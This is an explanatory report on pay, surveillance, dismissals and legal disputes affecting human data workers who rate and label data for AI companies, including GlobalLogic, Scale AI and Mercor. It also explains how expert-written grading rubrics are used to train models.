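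Leave also depended on the contract. Permanent staff had paid holidays, sick leave and other time off. Temporary staff whom GlobalLogic hired directly had only sick leave, and agency staff had none of these unless local law required it. Over Thanksgiving, Christmas and New Year, a worker without holiday pay lost six days' wages in six weeks, or about $840 for an average generalist working full time. The union's survey found that 35 per cent of raters had holiday pay and 15 per cent had sick leave. Under the rules in the same letter, everyone with holiday pay should also have had sick leave, so some respondents probably misunderstood their entitlements.

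With several firms involved, workers could also go unpaid. Cooper went 28 days without pay because neither his agency nor GlobalLogic would accept responsibility, and his boss eventually paid him through Venmo, a payment app.

About 70 per cent of the promoted raters in the union's survey had received no raise, and according to the letter, people were turning down reviewer and pod lead jobs as a result. This could affect quality, because the checking may then fall to less experienced raters.

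### A union's survey of American data workers

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through workers' networks. The respondents named 28 employers, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

The union wants to recruit these workers, and people with a grievance are more likely to find and complete its survey, so the percentages can't be generalised to all American data workers. Oxford Economics' much more positive survey of annotators on Outlier has the opposite weakness, because Scale AI paid for it. Both surveys found that workers value flexible hours, which is more convincing because a union and a company both reported it. Many of the union's respondents wanted to stay if pay and conditions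 improved. A third had a disability, and some told interviewers that they couldn't manage a job outside the home.

Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. GlobalLogic's generalists earned more. Gill said Telus paid $12 to $14 an hour.

Much of the time at the computer was unpaid. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks to appear, and a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent were paid for waiting. Someone who works 29 paid hours at $15 and waits another eight without pay averages $11.76 an hour. Of the 22 respondents who had worked out their own effective pay, 73 per cent believed it had at some point fallen below the minimum wage.

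Just over a quarter of respondents received no pay for training, including 56 per cent of independent contractors and 10 per cent of full-time employees. More than half weren't paid for the tests they took to qualify for work. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also report that 87 per cent "regularly" received tasks they weren't trained for, but they count anyone to whom this happened at least once a month. Forty-six per cent said it happened several times a week or more.

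Twenty-three per cent had health insurance from their employer, and a quarter relied on public assistance, mostly food aid and Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. Sixty-two per cent said their employer offered no mental health support. Twenty-two per cent had access to therapy by phone or video, 11 per cent had paid "wellness time", and 1 per cent had a limit on the hours they spent with disturbing material.

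Seventy per cent had received a consent form for such material, and 11 per cent said refusing to sign would cost them their job. At GlobalLogic, Sawyer declined to sign and kept her job, though she went on doing the same work. A contractor there from the agency Cynet said managers had called the form mandatory, and raters had to ask a team leader before leaving a task about suicide or child abuse.

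### Talking about pay

On 21 January 2025, Levario and other union members sent their colleagues a survey on pay and conditions through GlobalLogic's internal chat channels. Two weeks later, the company banned the use of those channels for socialising during working hours. In a recorded meeting, a manager still encouraged staff to chat about films, books and pets, but said that talk about money and days off wasn't "work-appropriate to share with everyone". Levario complained to Hitachi. GlobalLogic's head of human resources replied on a Monday morning, and the company had fired Levario by one o'clock that afternoon.

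*Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) reports that GlobalLogic told Levario he had broken the new policy. American law protects employees who discuss their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. A ban on all private chat during working hours might have been legal, but an employer that allows talk about pets generally has to allow talk about pay. The recording is therefore strong evidence for the union.

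The company also fired Michael Bailey, another super rater, after he shared a recording of his disciplinary meeting in a private chat for union members. Fraizer reports that one of the company's team leaders had got into the chat.

Hundreds of raters lost their jobs in early 2025, and some found out when their logins stopped working. AFP, in a report carried by CTV News, said almost 250 more were dismissed in September 2025, after several workers had complained about unequal pay and called for better conditions. Lauzon, who lost his job on 12 September, told AFP, "They just want docile annotators." He had campaigned with the union for sick leave and affordable health care.

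GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google said that GlobalLogic, as the employer, was responsible for working conditions. Google also said that it audits its suppliers and expects them to treat workers fairly. It had given much the same answer in February, when it named Hitachi as the employer.

Retaliation could explain why some organisers lost their jobs, but it less obviously explains all 250 dismissals, since AFP mentions only several people who complained. GlobalLogic may have had less work from Google, or may have used a real cut to get rid of critics. Comparing dismissal rates for union members and their colleagues would help test these explanations, but nobody has published those numbers.

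The union took its complaints to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the right to organise. Progress has been slow. President Trump had dismissed a board member in January 2025, which left too few members to decide cases. The NLRB's *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025) lists the union's February charge, over retaliation and coercive rules, as still open that December. A March charge alleging surveillance, in a docket that also names Digitive, was open in November 2025. The union filed another over a dismissal in May 2025, which a second docket on GlobalLogic and Hitachi showed as open in April 2026. An individual in Florida also filed a retaliation charge in December 2025. The NLRB's *Global Logic Inc* (2025) showed it as still open in late November 2026 but doesn't identify that person as a rater.

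If the workers win, the board can order GlobalLogic to change its rules and rehire people with back pay, but it can't impose punitive damages. None of these charges names Google, so they won't settle whether Google shares responsibility as an employer.

*Google Will Appeal NLRB's Joint Employer Ruling* (Smith, 2026) reports that on 8 April 2026 the NLRB ruled that Google was a joint employer of contract staff at Accenture Flex and ordered it to bargain with their union. The NLRB refused to reopen its earlier finding on joint employment because Google had offered no new evidence. The ruling covers different workers, and GlobalLogic's raters would have to show that Google controls their work to a similar degree. If the ruling survives the appeal, though, Google will find it harder to answer every complaint by saying that the contractor is responsible.

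### Teaching a model to rate

In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, 36 per cent of raters believed they were training a replacement for their own job, and 52 per cent believed they were doing so for other people's jobs. A Digitive worker in Texas had more direct evidence, having rated "AI tasks that were literally about rating AI tasks".

An automatic rater can learn to predict people's scores much as a reward model does. If its scores match the raters' closely enough on new answers, the developer can stop paying people to rate that type of answer and keep a few to check samples.

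AI grading is much cheaper than human rating. A generalist who earns $17.47 an hour and completes 12 tasks an hour costs about $1.46 a task in wages alone, while Banerjee and colleagues priced an AI comparison at one to two cents. But the worker's account doesn't establish what Google planned. A company that uses AI to grade answers needs people to check the grades even if it never intends to dismiss anyone, and the tasks in Texas may have been part of that checking.

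The shrinking workforce is consistent with replacement. GlobalLogic had about 1,800 raters in January 2025 and about 1,400 by May, before the dismissals that AFP reported. If it hired nobody in the meantime, more than a third of the jobs had gone by the end of September. A project ending or work moving to a cheaper contractor would also produce these figures.

An automatic rater would also learn the habits of the people it copies. If they had five minutes and asked Gemini for the facts, it would learn to approve the claims Gemini tends to make. A client may also accept a tool that does less than the workers did. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer who works on Google projects for Accenture, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that her team had felt safe because their AI tool couldn't check all 400 of the style guidelines they applied. The number of guidelines is now falling to about 200.

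## Pay and management on Scale AI's Remotasks and Outlier

People who find AI work through an online platform deal mostly with software, whereas GlobalLogic's raters could take a complaint to a manager. Scale AI, a San Francisco company that sells training data, runs two such platforms, Remotasks and Outlier. Remotasks offers labelling jobs that range from 100 photographs to a video several hours long, according to Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop*. Outlier recruits people with specialist knowledge to write prompts, rank chatbots' answers and correct mistakes. Scale treats workers on both platforms as independent contractors.

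In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, the Austrian privacy group noyb puts Outlier's workforce at more than 900,000 but doesn't say how many are active in a given week. It lists Meta, OpenAI, Google and the US government among Scale's customers. Meta has also owned 49 per cent of Scale since June 2025. Scale doesn't owe contractors any minimum hours, so it loses little by having more workers than tasks, while the workers lose the time they spend looking for tasks.

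### One week on Outlier

Ana is an invented biology graduate who joins Outlier, but workers' accounts and Scale's documents describe most of what happens to her. On Monday she photographs her identity card and records a video of her face for Persona, which checks identities for Scale. She then takes an unpaid biology test. Such tests let a platform avoid interviewing thousands of applicants. In WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026), Joan Kinyua, a former labeller who is now president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association (DLA), called the entry tests in this trade difficult.

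Ana passes, and Outlier offers her $20 an hour, though other workers may get very different rates. Rojas reported in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* that Outlier advertised $30 to $50 an hour for experts in biology, Malay or coding in Spanish, while Remotasks paid around one US cent for tasks that could take hours. The one-cent figure is very unlikely to be typical, because few people would keep working for so little. Pay can also vary a lot within one language. According to Mushro (2025), in *From Double to Triple Burden*, a recording of Spanish from Spain can earn more than three times as much as a recording of Latin American Spanish. Mushro is affiliated with Sapien AI, another data company, and may have seen such rates first-hand.

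On Tuesday Ana logs in, finds no tasks and refreshes the page for an hour before one appears. Mushro describes María, a mother of two in Caracas, who starts looking for Remotasks work at 4 a.m. because the tasks may all be gone if she logs in 15 minutes late. Thomas Le Bonniec, a sociologist who studied Outlier for two years, told Reuters, "You work when the platform wants you to and there are tasks available." His research group, DiPLab in Paris, worked with noyb.

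Many platforms time each task, and workers who need longer may earn nothing extra. Telus raters, for example, had five minutes to check a three-hour video. Platforms also commonly measure accuracy by mixing in hidden test items whose answers they already know. Workers who can't tell which items are tests have to take care over all of them.

A short test is unreliable. Suppose a platform hides 20 test items in Ana's work and she must get at least 18 right. If she is right 95 per cent of the time, she will fail about one time in 13. A careless worker who is right 80 per cent of the time will pass about one time in five. With 100 items and a pass mark of 90, both mistakes become rare, at around one in a hundred. But the platform then has to pay for 100 labels it doesn't need.

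Longer tests don't help on matters of opinion, such as which of two replies sounds friendlier, because they measure agreement with the platform or its client, much as OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT's raters did. Workers who disagree may lose access.

Reviewers, often contractors themselves, also check some of the work, and their verdicts can affect pay. Ana's reviewer is satisfied, but María may earn nothing for several hours of work if her reviews are bad.

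On Thursday Outlier offers Ana a bonus for finishing a large number of tasks, but she goes to bed instead of trying for it. Le Bonniec heard from workers about bonuses of $100 to $200 for 200 tasks in 24 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises the Reuters report. Someone who slept for eight hours would have less than five minutes per task. The bonus adds only 50 cents to a dollar per task on average, but a worker who has done 190 tasks with an hour to go will lose all of it unless they finish the last ten in time, so they will probably do those ten less carefully.

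Her Friday project requires screen monitoring. Scale's tool can take a screenshot about once a minute and sometimes record video, according to a notice the company published in August 2026 (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*). The screenshots can include other tabs, private messages and information about other people. Scale deletes most of them after seven days and the video after 90. If the software detects something suspicious, Scale can suspend the account or withhold payment, in severe cases based on a single screenshot. Workers can refuse monitoring and remain on Outlier, but they can't do paid sessions on projects that require it.

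Ana turns the tool on and earns $200 for ten paid hours that week. She also spent three unpaid hours on the test, the instructions and waiting, so her effective pay is $15.38 an hour. If the reviewer had rejected two hours' work and Scale had refused to pay for it, she would have made $12.31 an hour.

Some of her unpaid time comes only once per project. If the project lasts four weeks, with ten paid hours a week and an hour of waiting in each week after the first, her average pay rises to $17.39 an hour. If it closes after a week and she has to take another test for the next one, her average stays near $15. An unstable supply of projects can therefore reduce a worker's pay even if the advertised rate stays the same.

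Anthropic, which noyb also lists as a Scale customer, told Rojas that it requires its data suppliers to pay labellers at least $16 an hour. Ana's $20 meets that minimum if only paid hours count, but not if all 13 do. Scale said that it makes its pay bands clear and that its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage in each country where it operates. Whether workers actually earn the minimum wage also depends on whether unpaid hours count.

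### What workers earn in Kenya, Latin America and the Philippines

WageIndicator and the DLA surveyed data workers in Kenya in 2026, at about the time Sama was laying off more than a thousand people. The 57 respondents were split fairly evenly between men and women. Their average age was about 27, and most had a bachelor's degree. In the previous month, women had earned an average of 21,850 shillings (about $170) from their main platform or outsourcing firm, and men 26,107 (about $200).

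These averages are not adjusted for working hours. When WageIndicator adjusted for hours, 94 per cent of the women and 72 per cent of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, although no minimum wage legally covers their work. Men may therefore have earned more per month partly because they worked longer. Kinyua believes that women earn much less than men for the same quality of work. That may well happen, but the published averages don't show how much of the difference comes from pay rates and how much from hours.

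A minimum wage is a low standard for people who have to buy their own electricity, internet access and insurance. WageIndicator therefore calculates a "Living Tariff", which adds these costs to what a person needs to live on. Only two in ten of the men (about six people) earned that much, and none of the women did. A few of these men did so by working extremely long hours.

The women did an average of 20 hours of unpaid work a month. For a woman on average pay who worked 45 paid hours a week, the unpaid hours would reduce hourly earnings from about 112 shillings to 102. That 9 per cent loss is smaller than Ana's 23 per cent, but the woman can afford it less. Some men reported 229 paid hours in a month, or about 53 a week, which is far short of the 20-hour days that the DLA's vice-president, Ephantus Kanyugi, has heard about from members.

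WageIndicator calls the results preliminary, and a survey this small can't establish what Kenya's data workers earn in general. People answered voluntarily, through an association that campaigns for better pay, and some worked for outsourcing firms instead of platforms. Nine in ten respondents said they were worried about their future, and six in ten found the work mentally exhausting. Layoffs were in the news at the time, which probably affected the answers about insecurity but is less likely to have affected their pay for the month before.

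Mushro's evidence from Latin America is more limited. She surveyed 30 annotators between May and August 2025, found mainly through online communities and personal contacts. The platforms they used included Remotasks, Outlier, Appen and Telus. She reports that 71.4 per cent had two or more jobs and that half were paid for their work only sometimes or infrequently.

Those percentages are less precise than they look. Mushro also reports that 68.8 per cent of the respondents were women, but no whole number of people out of 30 gives that figure. It fits 11 out of 16, so nearly half the sample may not have answered the question. The 71.4 per cent could be as few as five people out of seven. The survey is better evidence of which problems workers face than of how common those problems are. The women mentioned low pay and missing benefits most often, followed by a lack of tasks.

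SOMO reports that workers in the Philippines who labelled data for Google's self-driving car division through Scale told Equal Times in 2025 that they earned less than the legal minimum and had no health insurance or similar protection. Their account contradicts Scale's pay policy more directly than the Kenyan survey does, since most of the Kenyans reached a comparable minimum. But a company that pays by the task can honestly expect people to earn the minimum if it bases the rate on a fast worker's speed and doesn't count time spent waiting. Publishing the typical time for each task, including rejected attempts, would help outsiders check whether workers earn the minimum.

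Many workers still want these jobs. Oxford Economics found that American annotators on Outlier valued the flexibility, and Mushro's respondents most often cited financial independence. María can look after her child and her elderly mother between tasks, which an office job would not allow. But she can't choose when tasks appear, so her flexibility is mostly being able to turn them down. Edwin Mwaura, who has labelled data in Kenya for eight years, told WageIndicator that the technology companies do provide work but should find out what it pays. Other employers don't value his experience, so he would have to start again if he left.

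### Closed accounts in Kenya

In March 2024, many Kenyan labellers suddenly lost access to Remotasks, and they say Scale still owed them money. Scale told Rojas that it had reduced its presence in Kenya, but said it had closed the labellers' accounts because they had broken its rules, and that it had paid for all completed tasks. Rule-breaking is a less convincing explanation for many people losing their accounts at once, in a country where the company was cutting back anyway, than for one person losing theirs.

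The dispute over pay may depend on what counts as "completed". A labeller might consider a task completed once it is submitted, while the platform might not count it until a reviewer accepts it. Scale's records should show which tasks were awaiting review when the accounts closed, but workers who can't log in can't see them, and those who kept no screenshots have little evidence to challenge the company's figures.

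Sama's employees could rely on redundancy law when their jobs ended, but a contractor has only what the platform's terms provide. Kenya has no law specifically on data annotation. In October 2025 the DLA was considering legal action against Remotasks.

The DLA had about 800 members that month and 1,100 by June 2026. Kanyugi says the DLA met and trained around 30,000 workers within six months. It has pushed for a code of conduct that would require platforms to give labellers an employment contract, fair pay, breaks and psychological support, and to let them organise. It also wants to end restrictive NDAs.

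The association's secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, has personal reasons to want psychological support. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes how Asia spent eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame. He then worked a second job messaging strangers as AI sex bots, with software assigning the characters he played. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder and eventually stopped. Koebler doesn't identify either employer, so Asia's account isn't evidence about Scale, but it shows how completely an algorithm can direct a person whom no company formally manages.

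### The American lawsuits

Workers in the United States have brought several cases against Scale. According to court documents that Rojas saw, they accuse it of failing to pay them, wrongly classifying them as contractors and exposing them to traumatic material without adequate protection. Plaintiffs said they had to talk to a chatbot about how to kill themselves, poison someone or commit murder. The cases were ongoing in October 2025, and Scale declined to comment.

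Developers have good reason to ask for such conversations, because a model learns to refuse a request for poison from examples of such requests, and people often find ways of asking that a program misses. Anthropic gave its workers a similar task in 2022. The dispute is over how a company should protect the people who do this work.

Scale told Rojas that it always warns workers about sensitive topics, that they can stop a task at any time, and that it provides mental health resources and an anonymous hotline. The right to stop is valuable, but workers paid by the task may lose money by using it, and may feel they have to carry on if few other projects are available. Paying them for the time they spent before stopping would make the choice freer.

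Contractor status also affects the unpaid hours. American minimum wage law protects employees, and employers normally have to pay them for compulsory training. It is less certain that employers must pay for time spent refreshing a page at home, because a court might find that the worker was free to do something else. If Ana won on training but not on waiting, she could claim for perhaps two of her three unpaid hours.

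California, where Scale has its headquarters, presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that it doesn't control how the person works, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the person has an independent trade in the same kind of work. A company that sells training data would struggle to argue that producing it is outside its usual business. But the state exempts some freelance writers, editors and translators, and its rules don't automatically protect people who work in other states.

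The evidence on whether Scale controls its contractors is mixed. They can decide when to log in, turn down tasks and work for competitors. Oskarina Fuentes, in Colombia, uses five platforms and earns between five and 25 cents a task. But a contractor whose screen the company captures every minute, and whose pay it can withhold because of one screenshot, doesn't look much like an independent business. Scale might argue that clients need this monitoring to protect their secrets, but a court could accept that and still regard the monitoring as control.

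### The complaints about tracking in Europe

On 27 October 2026 noyb filed five complaints about Outlier under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, each on behalf of one worker. Two went to Austria's regulator and one each to those of France, Italy and the Netherlands. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) explains that no single authority has taken the lead because Scale has no main office in the EU. The four regulators could therefore reach different conclusions. noyb wants them to investigate and consider fines, but none has ruled yet.

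noyb's complaints are about online trackers, identity checks and unanswered requests for data. A worker in the Netherlands recorded their browser traffic on 22 May 2026 and found connections to LinkedIn, Google, Fullstory and four other services, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). The recording is good evidence that Outlier's site contacted those services from that computer that day, but it can't show what the services did with the information or whether every worker has the same trackers. Reuters reported that the filings it saw mentioned up to 19 trackers.

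Fullstory, which website owners use to see how visitors behave, may be the most intrusive of these tools. The French complaint alleges that it logged cursor movements and keyboard input and contacted its servers every few seconds. DiPLab found that the resulting file could be used to replay a whole work session. Such software rebuilds the session from logged events rather than filming the screen, though the replay can look like a video. If the log includes everything a worker types, a viewer could also read sentences the worker deleted.

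Workers switch on Scale's own screen tool themselves, and the company says it can't record keystrokes unless they are visible on the screen. Scale's assurances about this tool don't cover the third-party trackers.

Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and said that it discloses its practices and requires consent for them. It told Reuters that it uses its tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential projects and pay people accurately, and that it does not sell workers' personal data or use it to train customers' models. Its March 2026 privacy policy discloses cookies, tracking pixels and the sharing of personal information with social media and advertising networks for marketing, though disclosure alone doesn't make such sharing lawful.

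Scale's explanation also fits some of its tools better than others. Screenshots can reveal that a worker is copying a client's secrets or billing for time spent on another website. Telling LinkedIn which page a worker has open seems unlikely to prevent either. noyb's lawyer Lisa Steinfeld Leiser asked, "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" Scale might answer, for instance, that it uses this data to advertise for more workers, but that would be marketing and would need its own legal justification.

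Scale would find it hard to justify screen monitoring by consent. Under the GDPR people must give consent freely, and someone who loses paid work by refusing may have little real choice. Scale seems to recognise this, as it says in its August notice that it does not rely on GDPR consent for the monitoring. It relies instead on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that requires a company to weigh its needs against the worker's rights. Regulators would then have to ask whether a picture every minute is necessary, or whether one every ten minutes would catch most fraud.

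Under its policy, Scale may collect identity documents, selfies and facial measurements to verify workers' identities when they sign up and periodically afterwards, and may keep this data for up to two years after their last contact. noyb alleges that the checks are invasive, that Scale repeats them without explanation and that they break the EU's rules on biometric data (physical characteristics used to identify a person). Scale's concern about fraud is easier to accept here. Because pay depends so heavily on location and qualifications, people have a reason to borrow or buy someone else's account, and a client that pays for a biologist's judgement needs to know that a biologist gave it. But the risk of fraud is a stronger reason for checking who is working than for keeping their facial data for up to two years.

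In the third complaint, noyb says Outlier never replied to four workers who requested their personal data between December 2025 and May 2026. Former moderators in Africa did get some documents when they made similar requests to Teleperformance and Sama. This complaint should be the easiest to settle, because if Scale did reply, it can produce the letters.

noyb has also asked the regulators to look at how Outlier distributes tasks. Le Bonniec compared its bonuses with those of the delivery company Glovo, which Italy's privacy regulator fined in 2021 over what he regards as similar game-like incentives. If the regulators agree with him, the case could extend from the data Scale collects to the way its software manages people.

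## Doctors, lawyers and other experts who write grading criteria

Outlier's biologists are part of a fast-growing market in professional knowledge. Chatbots trained on raters' preferences had become good at sounding clever, but they still weren't reliable enough for much professional work. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code works. A computer can't test a legal brief or a financial analysis in the same way, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars paying professionals to write down what a good one must contain.

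This account comes from Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 of these workers for The Verge. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) is a Chinese translation of his article. AI feedback has made simple comparisons cheap, but raters without specialist training can't reliably judge medical answers.

### Who supplies the experts, and what they earn

Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 as a recruitment site that used AI interviews to match foreign engineers with technology companies. AI developers kept asking it for professionals who could produce training data, so it changed its business to supply them. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). In November 2026 it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody,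 2026).

Mercor's competitors also advertise their experts' credentials. Surge AI's experts include lawyers who have argued before the US Supreme Court, and Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees. Handshake, a job site for people early in their careers, also connects them with AI training work. In August 2025 the site had over 16 per cent fewer job adverts than a year before, and 26 per cent more applications per advert. The suppliers also recruit chefs, private detectives and wildlife scientists, and one advert asked for an expert in the humour of young North American teenagers.

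Pay depends heavily on the profession. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) lists advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. A writer whom Dzieza calls Katya discovered Mercor through a copywriting advert with pay starting at $45. Ngo's *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (2025) puts Mercor's average rate at $90.

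Mercor's accounts suggest that few people earn such rates for many hours. The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026 and pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a summary of a report by The Information. That is about $410 million for contractors in six months. Foody writes that more than five million experts in Mercor's network are "getting paid" to train AI, but $410 million split among five million people would be $82 each.

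Mercor told Dzieza that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform in a given week. They would average about $525 a week, which is less than six hours' work at $90 an hour. If they worked 20 hours a week, that would be about $26 an hour. The calculation is rough because the figures come from different months, but Mercor can hardly have both average pay of $90 an hour and a mostly full-time workforce.

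### Writing the criteria

On her first project, Katya joined several hundred people writing questions for a chatbot. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and then a detailed rubric for grading answers. Each task took hours. Other workers grade the rubrics, or use them to grade chatbots' answers. Some write out the reasoning behind an ideal answer step by step, in the style a chatbot uses to work through a problem.

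Clients sometimes want rubrics only for questions that their model gets wrong. These questions are hard to find because models fail in ways that are difficult to predict. A model might solve an advanced physics problem and then tell a traveller to change between two train lines that don't connect.

For more complicated tasks, Mercor puts together teams of consultants, bankers or lawyers to play the staff of an imaginary company. They get email accounts and calendars and produce a hundred or more documents, for instance about whether a mining company should start building data centres. One worker remembered spending several 16-hour days on this work. A second team then uses the documents to devise tasks that a model working inside the imaginary company fails, and writes rubrics for grading them.

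### How a rubric produces a score

A rubric can include negative points for serious mistakes. An answer's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible total.

A doctor might write criteria for a chatbot's answers to a question about sudden chest pain. Telling the user to call an ambulance earns 7 points, listing other warning signs earns 5 and using plain language earns 3, while recommending aspirin without asking about allergies loses 6. An answer that says in plain language to call an ambulance and take an aspirin, without asking about allergies, gets 7 + 3 − 6 = 4 of 15 possible points, or 27 per cent. An answer that lists the warning signs in medical jargon and never mentions an ambulance scores higher, with 5 points, or 33 per cent.

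If the doctor had taken off only 4 points for the aspirin, the first answer would have scored 40 per cent. A developer using the rubric as a test would then have ranked it above the second answer, and one using the rubric for training would have pushed the model towards answers like the first.

OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of how chatbots handle medical conversations, has 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 grading criteria written by clinicians, or nearly ten per conversation. Doctors could not reread every answer each time a developer changes a model, so a GPT-4 model applies the criteria.

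The doctors' criteria are useful only if the grader applies them as a doctor would. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested AI graders on roughly 3,000 HealthBench prompts, each paired with an answer that a practitioner had approved and an altered version of that answer. Graders of every size chose the approved answer more often when they had a rubric, and small models improved the most. But a deliberately altered answer may be easier to spot than the worse of two ordinary chatbot answers.

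### Training on the scores

Gunjal and colleagues, who work at Scale AI, also used rubrics to train a model. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered each question 16 times, and a second model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers. Training then made Qwen more likely to give the answers that scored above average for that question. Anyone can read the criteria in a rubric, whereas InstructGPT's reward model learned raters' preferences from their rankings.

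The grader could judge each criterion separately and add up the points, or read the whole rubric and give one mark out of 10. The single mark worked better. Compared with training on marks that the grader gave without a rubric, training on this mark raised scores by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

The HealthBench gain may be inflated, because GPT-4o-mini graded the model's answers in both training and the final test, so the model could have learned what that grader scores highly. The science gain is smaller but more reliable, because that test has an answer key.

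In a further experiment, the team compared clinicians' rubrics with AI-written ones, using 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| What the training used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Experts' answers, for the model to imitate | 20.4% |
| An AI grader's marks, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Marks for how well an answer compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
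| AI-written rubrics, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Clinicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubrics, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

AI-written rubrics worked about as well as the clinicians' when the AI could consult a reference answer, which the team treats as a substitute for an expert. Rubrics the AI wrote without one were barely better than simply comparing answers with the reference. A developer may therefore still need a doctor's knowledge, but could get it by having the doctor write one good answer instead of ten carefully worded criteria, which would take less of the doctor's time.

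One flawed AI-written rubric in the paper is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. Of the rubric's 22 points, 5 are for applying the formula and 5 are for recommending the safe dose. An answer that fails to mention the risk loses only 1 point.

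Suppose an answer applies the formula (5 points), uses the patient's data (3) and notes that such a severe case needs caution (2), but recommends all 780 units without mentioning the risk (−1). It scores 9, the same as an answer that just recommends 150 units (5) and explains why a full correction would be dangerous (4).

In the experiments, the team replaced these points with four standard weights: 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. The safe answer then scores 49 per cent and the dangerous one 38. Most of that difference comes from the heavier weight on the pitfall.

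The weights had little effect on scores averaged over many questions. A model trained without them scored 38.8 per cent, and one trained with them scored 37.2 per cent. Leaving out the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the AI-written pitfalls were too weak to help, because it takes experience to predict which mistakes a model will make. If they are right, doctors could contribute most by describing dangerous answers.

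Later studies have trained models on rubrics that experts wrote. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one study in which this training improved the scores of models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters on tests they hadn't trained for. Other researchers combine rubrics with automatic checks, so that a model loses points for bad reasoning even when its final answer to a maths problem is correct.

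### Sudden endings and falling pay

An AI called Melvin interviewed Katya for the job, speaking in a male voice through her laptop and asking specific questions about her CV. She found the interview odd but fairly pleasant. Before starting work, she had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software.

Her first project paused after two days, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. She had been saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat. Mercor then offered her another project on a Sunday evening, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes after she signed. A third project was almost the same as the first, but she also had to find questions the model couldn't answer. She had the same amount of time and earned $8 an hour less. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed had been asked to do more in less time and for less pay.

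The largest known case is Musen, a Mercor project on which thousands of contractors analysed videos for Facebook and Instagram. On 11 November 2025 Mercor told them the project was ending because its scope had changed, though they had expected work until December. Ngo reports that Mercor then offered them places on a new project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21. One contractor who moved said the tasks were nearly identical.

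Mercor said in an email that Nova would give people "greater earning stability and consistent access to work". Steadier work could make up for a lower rate, but someone who had worked 30 hours a week on Musen would need more than 39 on Nova to earn the same. Foody said the job descriptions had made clear that Musen was temporary. That explains why Musen could end, but not why similar work then paid 24 per cent less. Mercor's head of communications called the contractors' claims "inaccurate" without giving details.

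Mercor tracks its contractors' working time to the second with a program called Insightful. A screenwriter whom Dzieza calls Chris said that Mercor could deduct time the program classed as unproductive, and that if he stopped typing for several minutes, he got a message to check whether he was working. Colleagues who went over the time limit disappeared from the project. Chris began switching the timer off while he read instructions and when a task took too long.

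This unpaid work also distorts Mercor's records. If enough people hide the extra time, a five-hour task will appear to take four, and a manager will have a reason to shorten the limit again.

The companies say they need the software to record hours accurately and catch people who use AI, which they forbid because clients are paying for human knowledge. But pressure also encourages people to cheat. When the limit for one retail specialist's tasks fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, she turned Insightful off and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to write a question they couldn't answer. She then used a second chatbot to make the result sound human. A client that bought this question for her knowledge of retail would be testing its model on a question based on another model's output.

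The monitoring could also matter in court. Workers have sued Scale AI over their status as independent contractors, and Mercor's workers could make a similar case, because a firm that tracks their time to the second and sets their time limits has a good deal of control over them. Mercor could answer that they are free to turn down projects and that it is open about the work being temporary.

Security failures can also end projects. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a cyberattack in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July, 茄子 reports. AI companies worry about such attacks because a supplier knows which tasks their models fail at and how they plan to fix this. The experts also have reason to worry, because they have given the supplier their work histories and consented to background checks.

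### Are experts training their replacements?

Mercor tells its experts little about what their work is for. Katya never found out whose model she was training. One Mercor agreement let workers say only that they provided expertise in some field to help a leading AI lab improve its models.

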